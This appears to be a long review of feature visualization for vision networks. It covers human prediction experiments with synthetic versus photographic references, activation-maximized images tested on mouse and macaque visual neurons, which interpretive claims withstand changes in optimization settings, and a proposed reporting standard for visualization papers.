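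The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, and 50 crowd workers took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

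Synthetic images had a utility of only seven points, the same as photographs. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, so people could have achieved part of their score without knowing anything about the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw photographs and 0.14 among those who saw synthetic images. It was 0.28 among people who saw no references, probably because many relied on the same guess about the main object. Seeing synthetic images seems to have made people less likely to rely on that guess, without leading them to a common alternative.

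Accuracy averaged 67% but varied greatly between units. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored clearly below chance on another. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit's response.

### Nine networks and 767 units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network they were tested on.

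These scores came from the easiest possible pairs. For two networks, the researchers also tested pairs of photographs that produced slightly less extreme responses, around the 99th percentile at the strong end. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and also fell sharply with photographic ones, so extreme examples of either kind are little help in predicting a unit's more moderate responses.

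This study chose its visualization settings more carefully than the earlier ones. The researchers found that a fixed step count and a fixed weight on the diversity term did not transfer well between networks, and that the best values could differ even between two units in the same layer, so they set both for each unit. Every run took at least 2,500 steps and continued until the gradients stopped shrinking. They then searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset.

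This procedure makes activations comparable, but the pictures may still differ in clarity. If the optimizer can activate a unit far more strongly than the best photograph does, the unit gets a large diversity weight, which may add unrelated content. If the margin is smaller, the weight is smaller and the pictures may be more coherent. The researchers left most of the other choices as they were, although earlier work had tuned them mainly for GoogLeNet. They omitted synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no method they could justify.

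This tuning seems to explain one result. Accuracy with synthetic images declined as the networks became better classifiers, but accuracy with photographs showed no such trend. If units in better classifiers were simply harder to understand, both should have declined. The results for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 are consistent with this explanation. Its synthetic images were much more helpful than those of the ordinary version, perhaps because the recipe works better on networks trained this way.

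Later evidence suggests that the recipe is only part of the explanation. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with a program that uses a model of image similarity. The program compares each of the two new photographs with the strongly and weakly exciting references, then estimates the probability of a correct choice. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, and noise in the human data limits any method to a correlation of about 0.82. The program also correctly predicted which previously untested units people would find easy or hard.

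The team scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references, and found that better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. Some of the decline therefore appears even without synthetic images, although nine networks were too few to detect it.

### When researchers compared recipes

Fel and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether the recipe matters. They compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier recipe on the same class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and asked 174 people to choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. One group saw visualizations from the 2017 recipe, and a control group saw none. Two other groups saw MACO visualizations, one with a mask that hides unimportant areas and one without.

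In a pilot study that placed the squares as in 2021, the control group, which saw no visualization, was right 83% of the time because one square often covered only background. The team then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. Automated tests have a similar weakness. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in evaluation data that could inflate the scores of interpretability methods.

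In the main experiment, both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group and the group with the 2017 recipe. Fel and colleagues report the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. MACO without the mask was 0.92 above the control and 0.66 above the 2017 recipe, so the 2017 recipe was about 0.26 above the control. If people without pictures were right 60% of the time, accuracy would be 79% for MACO without the mask and 66% for the 2017 recipe.

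The 2017 recipe's advantage over the control was not statistically significant. But a rise from 60% to 66%, if real, would be close to the seven points in the 2021 experiment, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the recipe has no effect. The MACO result is more important here because changing the recipe changed what people could predict while the network, units and questions stayed the same.

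The experiment can't show which setting made the difference, because the two recipes also used different random transformations. It tested only class outputs, so a person who recognizes a crocodile in the visualization can choose the copy with the crocodile visible from ordinary knowledge. The word "crocodile" might have helped them just as much. Hidden units have no such label, so MACO's advantage may not carry over to them.

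In other recent comparisons, people judge the pictures rather than predict responses. In a user study by Görgün and colleagues, people rated how well visualizations of hidden units reflected photographs that strongly excited those units, and they rated VITAL higher than the other methods. Since VITAL optimizes its pictures to match such images, a high rating shows that the method works as intended, but not that people learn more about the unit.

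Zhou and colleagues hid the names of the methods from four human and two AI raters. For each of 100 features, raters saw four images per method, described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, against 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for the version of MACO they tested. Their descriptions also agreed most for EnergyDPS. However, images from a generator can give every rater the same clear but mistaken idea of a feature. Asking the raters to predict the feature's response to new photographs would have tested for this.

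How researchers display images can also affect scores. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports an average score of 67.0 on 1,000 image pairs when contours marked the active regions of the example images, and 70.6 when a coloured overlay did. The 3.6-point difference is about half the seven-point benefit of the synthetic images in the 2021 experiment, although the tasks differ. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants click where they think a feature is active, which is a finer test than choosing between two images. A click scores above chance if the activation there is higher than the mean.

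### What one recipe can tell us

| Experiment | Recipe for the synthetic images | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | 2017 recipe, run with Lucid | Number of images, and with it the diversity term |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 2017 recipe, nine images with a diversity term | Nothing |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | Extended version of the 2017 code | Step count and diversity weight, adjusted for each unit but not compared |
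| Fel and colleagues | 2017 recipe and MACO | Fixed magnitudes and transformations together |

None of these experiments varied the number of optimization steps alone or tested the effect of the random seed. Borowski and colleagues added the diversity term only when they showed nine synthetic images, so the objective also differed between their one-image and nine-image conditions. They noted that the settings could be tuned to each layer and that other methods might give different results.

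The first two experiments therefore judge the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1, and their scores are not an upper limit for feature visualization in general. Differences between units are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose that two recipes gave these accuracies for three units:

| Unit | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

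A researcher who used only recipe 1 would conclude that A is much easier to understand than B, but recipe 2 would support the opposite conclusion. Unit C is hard to understand with both recipes, which gives at least some reason to think the difficulty lies in the unit. Photographs provide a similar check. If people understand a unit well from photographs but badly from synthetic images, the recipe may just be unsuitable for that unit. In the nine-network study, scores for photographs and synthetic images were moderately correlated across units in a few networks, but not in general.

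### Are visualizations only meant to suggest hypotheses?

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody intended the images to be used alone, as they are in these experiments. Geirhos and colleagues quote the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* as saying that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Fel and colleagues blame some of the poor results on people using the images in isolation, and recommend combining them with other methods.

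In the 2021 experiment, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw only photographs. But participants had only a few seconds per question and could not run their own tests, while a researcher might study one unit for days. A surprising picture can be useful even if it doesn't improve quick guesses. For example, the varied pictures of the supposed dog-head unit suggested that it responds to fur.

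If visualizations are meant to suggest hypotheses, researchers can test how well they do so. One group would write down a hypothesis after seeing photographs, and another after seeing the same photographs with visualizations. The researchers would then use each hypothesis to predict responses to new images, including edited ones that show fur without eyes or eyes without fur. Visualizations would be useful for this purpose if the second group's hypotheses were right more often, or if that group more often found a correct hypothesis that the first had missed.

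Geirhos and colleagues collect statements from the literature that visualization helps answer "what the network detects". This is a stronger claim than saying that visualization suggests hypotheses, so someone who makes it can't dismiss a failed prediction test by saying that the images were only a starting point.

### An experiment that varies the settings

An experiment to measure the effect of the settings needs to visualize the same units under several recipes. Four recipes could combine two step counts (512 and 2,560) with two parameterizations (ordinary Fourier coordinates and fixed magnitudes). Everything else, including the random transformations, would stay the same. In two further conditions, people would see either photographs or no reference images.

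For each unit and recipe, the researchers would make three sets of images from different seeds and use them all without selecting the best. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend averaging their automated score over repeated runs whenever an explanation method involves chance. That score could also screen many more recipes with little effort, and people could then test the most promising ones. The researchers would first need to check the score against human answers for each kind of picture, because its similarity model might give higher scores to recipes whose output looks like photographs.

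Each reader would see every recipe but each unit only once, so that nothing learned from one picture could help with another picture of the same unit. Readers would not know the recipes' names or which one the researchers expected to work best. They would still notice differences in style, which is another reason to score predictions instead of impressions.

The analysis could use an extended version of the model in Fel and colleagues' experiment:

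log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + unit + recipe + reader + (unit × recipe) + image set

P is the probability of a correct answer and μ is the overall level. The unit term is high for units that people understand under every recipe. The recipe term is high for recipes that help across units, and the reader term is high for people who are good at the task. The unit × recipe term covers cases like A and B, where a recipe suits one unit better than another. The last term covers differences between sets made with different seeds.

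Fel and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for recipe, network, reader and class. They also tried a version in which the effect of the recipe could differ between networks. This version scored 11,482 on the measure they used to choose between models, where lower is better, and the simpler one scored 11,481. They kept the simpler one, but the difference is too small to show whether some recipes suit some networks better.

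The nine-network study gives a rough idea of how large an experiment needs to be. It used 84 units per network and 30 responses per unit. At an accuracy of about 75%, the measured difference between two recipes would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for a single unit, but only 1.2 points for the average over 84 units. The experiment could therefore detect a small average effect of the recipe, but not a ten-point effect on one unit.

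It could still estimate how much the effect varies between units. If the measured differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance alone would produce one of 11.2, the remaining standard deviation would be √(15² − 11.2²), or about 10 points. Comparing the three image sets would show how much of this remaining variation comes from the seeds.

Testing 84 units under six conditions, with 30 responses per unit in each condition, would take 15,120 responses. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. At that rate, this experiment would cost about $1,900. Repeating it with less extreme pairs of photographs would double the cost, but would show whether a better recipe helps people where their accuracy was close to chance in the 2023 experiment.

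## Synthesized images tested on neurons in visual cortex

One pass through the network computes an artificial unit's exact response to a synthesized image. Applying activation maximization to a living neuron is harder because nobody can write down the function that the neuron computes. Neuroscientists either fit a network to recordings of the neuron and optimize an image on that model, or use the neuron's measured firing to guide the search directly.

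Showing the animal an image synthesized from a model tests the image, because one that exploits a quirk of the model will produce a strong response in the model but not in the neuron. Bladon and Bent's images for human visual cortex have not been tested this way.

### Record, fit, synthesize, show

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz ran the test on five awake mice. Their loop has four steps:

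1. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 grey photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times each, for half a second apiece. A microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images.
2. Overnight, the researchers trained a convolutional network to predict every neuron's response to a photograph. The network also took account of eye position, pupil size and running, which affect the responses.
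3. For 150 neurons per mouse, they ran activation maximization on the model of the neuron. They call the resulting image the neuron's most exciting input.
4. On later days, they found the same neurons again under the microscope and showed the mouse all 150 images, 20 times each.

The repeated photographs in the first step show how much a neuron's response varies when the image stays the same. This noise limits how accurately any model can predict the response, and the network reached 77.8% of the achievable accuracy.

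Each optimization run started from white noise. To keep fine patterns out of the images, the researchers trained four copies of the network from different random weights and followed the average of their gradients, which weakens any pattern that excites only one copy. They also blurred the image after every step, less and less as the run went on, and filtered the gradient to weaken its fine waves. In these 64-pixel-wide images, the filter halved the finest wave relative to the coarsest, which is much weaker than the effect of Lucent's default coordinates. The averaging and blurring therefore probably did most of the smoothing.

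A strong response in the animal shows that the smoothed image works, regardless of how the researchers chose these settings. But it doesn't rule out that a more finely detailed image would have worked better.

### How the images compared with others

The most exciting inputs contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Textbooks describe V1 neurons as responding to Gabor patterns, patches of stripes that fade towards the edges, so Walker and Sinz found the best Gabor pattern for each neuron according to the model, and the best of 5,000 new photographs. They also compared the best image from a linear model, which predicts the response from a weighted sum of the pixels. That image is a picture of the weights, as for a first-layer neuron in an artificial network. They equalized brightness and contrast for the synthetic images and the cropped photographs.

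| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the most exciting input | Significantly more | Significantly more to the comparison image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthesized images excited neurons much more than ordinary photographs did, at least in the model. On average, only 1.6% of the 5,000 photographs reached half the predicted response to the most exciting input, and 0.04%, or two photographs, reached three quarters of it. The best photographs closely resembled the synthesized images, so the corners and checkerboards are unlikely to be artifacts of the optimization.

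The first row probably overstates the advantage for a typical V1 neuron. Among the neurons that both models predicted well, the researchers chose those where the network most outperformed the linear model.

The images also passed a version of the 2009 cross-activation check run on living neurons. Each neuron consistently responded more strongly to its own image than to the images made for the other neurons.

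### Twenty exciting images for one neuron

Runs from different starting noise produced images of the same shape. Walker and Sinz concluded that local maxima were not a problem and that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a response can have a single peak and still be very flat in some directions. Take the response

f(x, y) = 1 − x² − y²/100

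Every run with small steps ends at (0, 0), so even a hundred runs would not show that the response hardly depends on y. The response stays at or above 85% of its maximum for changes of up to 3.9 in y, but only up to 0.39 in x.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, searched for such directions. The team, which included Walker and Sinz, synthesized 20 "varied exciting inputs" for each neuron by minimizing

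L = average over i of max(0.85 − rᵢ/r\*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r\* is the predicted response to the most exciting input, and d is the pixel distance between two images. The first term becomes zero once every image reaches 85% of r\*. The second pushes the two most similar images apart. Rewarding the average distance instead would allow a few clusters of nearly identical images. For each neuron, the researchers used the largest λ that kept all 20 images above 85% of r\*.

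The 2017 diversity term has no such floor. But even with the floor, images can include irrelevant content, such as the unnecessary eyes in the earlier example of a fur detector. The 20 images show what an image can contain while the neuron still responds, and some of that content may not be necessary for the response.

The team first tried the method on simulated neurons with known invariances. For a simulated simple cell, which responds to stripes in one position, the 20 images were nearly identical. For a simulated complex cell, which responds to the same stripes wherever they fall, the stripes shifted from image to image. Real neurons mostly lay between these extremes. Many had a receptive field (the area of the image that affects the neuron) that the researchers call bipartite. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any crop of a particular texture.

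### Does the variation come from the neuron?

If the model predicts equally strong responses to two images but only one excites the living neuron, the model is wrong about the other. Ding and colleagues tested 500 neurons in eight mice with all 20 of their images, showing each image once. The average response was 75% of the response to the most exciting input, somewhat below the predicted 85%.

An average of 75% could come from 15 perfect images and five useless ones, so for 149 neurons the researchers showed ten of the images 20 times each. Of these 1,490 images, 18.4% fell significantly short of the 85% level, or 3.0% after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the rest may also have fallen short, because 20 noisy responses are too few to detect a small shortfall. The researchers estimated the typical image at 64–73%. The neurons therefore tolerate most of the variation among the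 images, but less well than the model predicted.

Although mice have poor eyesight, the images apparently didn't look the same to them. From the activity of the surrounding V1 population, the researchers could tell two of a neuron's images apart 80% of the time for the median neuron, against 50% by chance. Being close to the most exciting input was also not enough to make an image work. As in the example with x and y, the direction of the change mattered more than its size. Images that were closer to the most exciting input than any of the 20, but differed from it in random directions, produced only 55% of the response to the varied exciting inputs. Photographs that were similarly close produced 63%.

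For 97 neurons, Ding and colleagues also varied the starting image, the random weights of the models, the network architecture, the measure of distance and the synthesis method. The new sets of images resembled the original set for the same neuron more than they resembled other neurons' sets, so it is unlikely that one setting created the invariances. However, they made the comparison in the model, and the standard is fairly low because a set could meet it and still lack one kind of image.

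The stronger evidence for the bipartite description comes from tests of new images built from it. The team kept the fixed part of each most exciting input and filled the other part with random crops of a texture optimized for the neuron. These images produced 86% of the response to the varied exciting inputs, whereas filling the whole receptive field with texture produced 31%. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs also weakened the response, as did using another neuron's texture. Researchers have not reported comparable tests for the V-shape description of unit 55.

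### Searching without a model

Searching for images with a neuron's recorded responses avoids errors in a fitted model. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in awake macaques in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. A learned generator turned codes into images, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly selected and recombined the codes of the images that excited the neuron most. They used a genetic algorithm because a neuron's firing provides no gradient. The evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, and a new image's similarity to the evolved images predicted the neuron's response to it.

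The disadvantage is that every evaluation requires showing the animal an image, and the neuron's response is noisy. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested how much the starting point matters by running the method on artificial units instead. They ran each search from ten random starts, with 10,000 images per search. The final activation typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed in their pixels.

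They then blended pairs of final pictures by mixing the pictures' codes. In the deeper layers, the halfway blend excited the unit less than either original. The successful pictures may belong to separate groups, or they may form one curved band, with the straight path between two pictures falling outside it, and their similar activations are compatible with both explanations.

When Xiao and Kreiman started searches from a unit's 20 best photographs out of more than 1.4 million, the searches in deeper layers reached higher activations than those with random starts. Starting from the unit's worst or middling photographs worked about as well as starting at random. Experimenters rarely know a neuron's best photographs in advance, so random starts are a reasonable choice, but they may miss images that would activate the neuron more strongly.

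### Two generators at one recording site

The choice of generator also affects the result. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured this in two macaques by running two searches at the same recording site in the same session. One used DeePSim, which produces texture-like pictures from codes of 4,096 numbers. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects from codes of 256 numbers. The researchers mixed the two sets of pictures at random, showed each picture for a tenth of a second, and scored it by the firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared.

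They counted a search as successful if it raised the firing rate significantly above its level in the first two rounds. The outcome depended on the brain area:

| Area, from early to late in visual processing | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

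BigGAN did not increase firing at any of the V1 sites. In the inferotemporal cortex, both generators increased firing about equally often, and when both succeeded, they reached nearly the same firing rate.

The pictures themselves looked very different. At one inferotemporal site, BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface. Someone who saw only the first picture might have described the site as responding to birds. In the Harvard Gazette article *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" is tempting but can be a trap.

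As with unit 55, the site might respond to unrelated things or to something the pictures share. Wang and Ponce favour a shared local feature, such as the curved edge that also appears in the bird's neck. To test this, they mapped which regions of the pictures best predicted the firing. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 at the same site and about zero between different sites. A network's internal responses to the final pictures were also more alike for the same site (0.414) than for different sites (0.397). Both differences are statistically reliable, but the second is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. These results suggest that the pictures share some content, but don't show that it explains the whole response. Most sites also recorded several neighbouring neurons at once, so the two kinds of picture could have excited different cells.

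Although the firing rates were equal, the timing of the responses also differed. In the inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim's images produced the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds, and BigGAN's from 110 milliseconds onwards. The score did not show this difference because it averaged over both periods.

Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture, training and how they represent images, and that the experiment doesn't isolate which difference matters. They argue that BigGAN can't just be harder to search, since DeePSim would then have had the advantage in every area. This is a good argument against a general handicap, but it doesn't show that whole objects made BigGAN effective in the later area. The result may not apply to artificial classifiers. When the researchers ran the same comparison on artificial units, DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer,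 including the one that classifies objects.

They also tested whether BigGAN searches had reached a peak by gradually changing the final picture in 10 to 20 directions and measuring the neuron's response. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the clearly varying response curves were bell-shaped, and 12% only rose or only fell. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A curve that keeps rising means that a picture further in that direction would produce a stronger response, so weaker searches often stopped before reaching a peak.

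### Where the comparison with artificial units breaks down

The gap between the predicted 85% and the measured 75% in mice could be detected only because the neuron is independent of the model. An artificial unit has no such gap because the optimizer works on the unit itself, so scoring the finished image again only repeats a number the optimizer has already computed. The noise image that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper would pass that test perfectly. Success in living neurons therefore doesn't show that visualizations of artificial ones are reliable.

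Even in the animal, a strong response shows only that an image excites the neuron, and other kinds of image may excite it as well. The most exciting image also may not be a good guide to the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Walker and Sinz used each neuron's most exciting input as a template, predicting a stronger response the better a photograph matched it pixel by pixel. The linear model's image excited most neurons less than this input did, but it was the better template for predicting their responses to 100 test photographs. These ordinary responses make up most of a neuron's activity. When Ding and colleagues used their model to search 41 million pieces of photographs, only 0.006% reached 85% of the response to the most exciting input.

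## Which claims survive a change of settings and what papers should report

The noise image that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper supports only the claim that this image excites the network's bell pepper output. The images that Ding and colleagues made for neurons in mouse visual cortex support much more, because the team also varied how they generated the images and tested new ones based on their description of the neurons.

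Researchers use visualizations to support five kinds of claim about a unit. The table runs from the least demanding to the most.

| Claim | Settings that could overturn it | Evidence needed besides the visualization |
|---|---|---|
| This image excites the unit | Anything that separates the objective from the unit's own response, such as random transformations or a diversity term | The unit's response to the finished image, next to its responses to photographs |
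| The unit responds to this pattern across recipes | Seed, starting image, step size, step count, coordinates, regularizer | Photographs or drawings of the pattern |
| The unit responds to nothing else | An untried seed or starting image, or a prior that excludes the other pattern | Dataset examples across the activation range, controlled stimuli for rival descriptions, weights |
| The unit plays this role on natural images | Weak regularizers and long runs, which push the response beyond its natural range, or strong priors, which add natural-looking detail | Edited photographs, examples with moderate responses, weights |
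| The network relies on the unit for this | All of the above, because they affect what the unit seems to detect | Interventions that switch the unit off or change its weights |

The claims are ordered by how much evidence each usually needs, but they don't necessarily imply one another. For example, a network can rely on a unit that also responds to other things, and an experiment can show that the network relies on a unit without revealing what the unit detects.

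### What each claim needs

One pass through the network is enough to check that a finished image activates the unit. This check matters when the optimizer used a slightly different version of the unit. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, the units are features of a sparse autoencoder whose gates are either open or shut. Such a gate has no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth curve during optimization. An image could therefore raise the smoothed response while the real gate stays shut. The paper prints an activation map beside each image, which shows whether the real gate opened if the map was computed with that gate.

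The main subject of a picture often stays the same when the seed or starting image changes, as with CaffeNet's ostriches and Bladon and Bent's faces. Backgrounds, the number of objects, contrast and fine texture depend much more on the settings. Changing the prior can also change the subject, as when two priors produced a bird and a curved surface for the same site in a macaque's brain. A claim about the pattern should include only what pictures made with different settings have in common, which for the macaque site may be only a curved edge.

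Matching pictures cannot show that a unit responds to nothing else, however many there are. Even after nine matching runs, up to 28% of starts could still produce a different picture. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly have a similar weakness, because they come from one end of its activation range. *Probing the Probes* cites an argument by Fong and Vedaldi for showing images from several parts of the range. A researcher who does this can report a measured share, such as the proportion of strong responses that involve the pattern, instead of claiming that the unit responds to nothing else.

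Agreement between recipes also doesn't show what a unit does on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They demonstrated this on a layer of ResNet-50 by adding a component to each of its 512 units that switches on only when the activation goes beyond the range that photographs produce. The network's accuracy on photographs didn't change. But visualizations usually go well beyond that range, so the optimizer excited the added components, and all 512 units produced nearly the same picture.

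Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a clear-cut case, although the path-similarity test also found a mismatch in an unmodified network. The experiment gives a reason to be suspicious of a picture that activates a unit far more than any photograph does.

*Probing the Probes* shows how to test on photographs what a visualization suggests. The researchers trained directions in ResNet-50's activity to separate images that contain a concept, such as a car, from images that don't. The visualization for "car" contained roads and vegetation, which suggested that the direction partly detected the background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs at random, accuracy averaged over many concepts dropped from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

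They also trained directions to match the outlines of the objects. The same recipe produced pictures with less background for these directions, and their accuracy fell only from 63% to 59%. The roads in the first picture therefore probably did not come from the recipe alone. Part of the drop may be because pasted backgrounds look unnatural. The pictures did not show that directions for buildings often relied on the upper corners of photographs, perhaps to check for sky. The researchers found this mainly by mapping which regions contributed to the response.

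To show that a network relies on a feature, researchers have to intervene. *SALVE* does this by scaling the weights in a classifier's last layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ connects activation j to class i, cⱼ is how much the feature contributes to activation j, and α is the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature of a ResNet-18 brought the network's accuracy on churches close to zero and barely affected the other nine classes. The effect was consistent across ten autoencoders trained from different random weights.

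A second feature in the same network responded to towers, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed it on churches, presumably because the network has other ways to recognize a church. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Neither result would have been apparent from a picture of a tower.

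*SALVE* measures reliance by the value of α at which the class score, excluding its bias, falls to zero. Suppose two activations contribute 6 and 4 to a score of 10, with c equal to 0.5 and 0.1. The edited score is 6 · max(0, 1 − 0.5α) + 4 · max(0, 1 − 0.1α), which reaches zero at α = 10. A quicker estimate ignores the cut-off at zero and gives 10/(0.5 · 6 + 0.1 · 4), or about 2.9. *SALVE* found this estimate reasonable for most images with ResNet-18 but invalid for most with a vision transformer, so a reliance figure means little without the method used to calculate it. The edit also weakens any other feature that shares the same activations, so part of the drop in score may come from those features.

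### What recent papers report

*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) visualized neurons in five vision transformers of similar design trained on different data and tasks. The table compares its settings with those of two papers on sparse autoencoders, as reported in each paper's description of its visualization method.

| Setting | *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* | Ramtoula and colleagues | *SALVE* |
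|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3 for each of 16 combinations of settings | Not stated | Not stated |
| Starting image | Random Fourier coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.01 | Not stated | Random noise |
| Optimizer and step size | Adam, starting at 40 and decreasing | Step size of 1.0 or 0.1, depending on the network | Gradient ascent, step size not stated |
| Step count | 2,048 | 400 | A fixed number, not stated |
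| Regularizer strengths | Two penalties of 0.0001, four strengths of frequency scaling, shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, rotations up to 15 degrees, scaling up to 10% | Total variation penalty of 0.0005 | Two penalties without strengths, 8-pixel shifts, rotation and scaling without ranges |
| Selection of pictures | No rule for choosing among the 48 per feature | Neurons drawn at random | One run shown at three stages |
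| Controls | The 20 microscope images that excite each feature most | A network with random weights | Heatmaps on photographs, weight edits |

The superposition paper gives the fullest recipe, and its grid of 48 pictures per feature is a good test of how much the settings matter. The grid would be more useful if readers could see all of it for at least a few features. The recipe also shows why a step size means little by itself. Adam's first step in each coordinate is about 4,000 times the standard deviation of the starting noise, so the noise influences the direction of that step, but almost none of the noise can remain in the picture.

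*SALVE* leaves out the most numbers, although it says its code will be published. The omission does only limited damage because the paper's claim about reliance comes from the weight edits. The paper does at least show the picture developing in three stages, from noise through circular shapes to something like a golf ball.

Ramtoula and colleagues picked neurons at random, which prevented them from showing only the most striking ones. They also visualized a randomly initialized network to check that the patterns came from training. Both practices would be easy to adopt in other papers.

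They used different step sizes for different networks, which complicates the comparison. They describe late neurons in CLIP as responding to meaningful objects and those in DINOv2, a network trained without labels, as responding to complex abstract shapes. Some of this difference could come from the step size, which was 1.0 for CLIP and 0.1 for DINOv2. Step size can't explain why CLIP's pictures differ from those of MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, because both used 1.0. The random network apparently used 0.1, so it is a closer control for DINOv2 than for CLIP. The step sizes don't affect the paper's main conclusion, that the networks' features complement one another, because it rests on accuracy in 19 classification tasks.

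*Probing the Probes* kept Lucent's default transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* used MACO to visualize the neurons or autoencoder features that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph. For 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, the second paper checked whether the classifier gave the picture the same label as the photograph. For one vision transformer, the labels matched for 11% of the pictures made from neurons and 99% of those made from autoencoder features. For a ResNet-50 trained without labels, however, using the autoencoder lowered agreement from 79% to 48%.

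Publishing both results is good practice, but the test mainly supports the claim that the pictures activate the right units. The optimizer maximized the neurons or features that had most raised the class score, so a high score for that class partly results from how the pictures were made. Across all classes, the vision transformer's scores for a picture and its corresponding photograph had a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

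For its text explanations, the same paper selects the phrases that best match a picture, and its main evaluation measures how well those phrases match that picture. This gives the paper's method an advantage over those that match phrases to the photograph. A misleading phrase can still score well if the picture misrepresents the decision.

Five papers are too few to show how common any of these practices is. The gaps are easy to fill, though, since each number missing from the table must have existed in someone's code.

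### A reporting standard

The minimum below takes little work and is enough for papers that use pictures to illustrate a conclusion supported by other evidence. Papers whose conclusion depends on the pictures should also report the fuller set.

| What to report | Reason | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The full recipe, including every strength and range, and the code version | Defaults differ between libraries and can change between versions | Minimum |
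| At least five seeds, with all pictures shown or chosen by a stated rule | A hand-picked image partly reflects what the researcher hoped to see | Minimum |
| Response against steps for each run, on a logarithmic axis | A rising curve means that the picture may be an intermediate result | Minimum |
| The final response next to the strongest dataset examples | A weak response suggests that the prior dominated, and an extreme one that the picture left the natural range | Minimum |
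| The same recipe on a network with random weights | Patterns that remain don't depend on training | Minimum |
| At least two kinds of starting image and two unrelated priors | Seeds alone keep the runs in one part of image space, and related priors can share a bias | Fuller set |
| A measure of similarity between runs, with baselines | Readers can't judge hundreds of pictures by eye | Fuller set |
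| Dataset examples across the activation range | The strongest examples say little about ordinary responses | Fuller set |
| A prediction fixed in advance and tested on new images | A description can fit the pictures that inspired it and nothing else | Fuller set |
| An intervention, if the paper claims that the network relies on the unit | A response doesn't show that later layers use it | Fuller set |

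A simple rule for choosing pictures is to show the first five seeds or the run with the median response. Another researcher could not apply "the clearest picture" as a rule. If space is short, the paper can show one image per unit and put the rest in an appendix.

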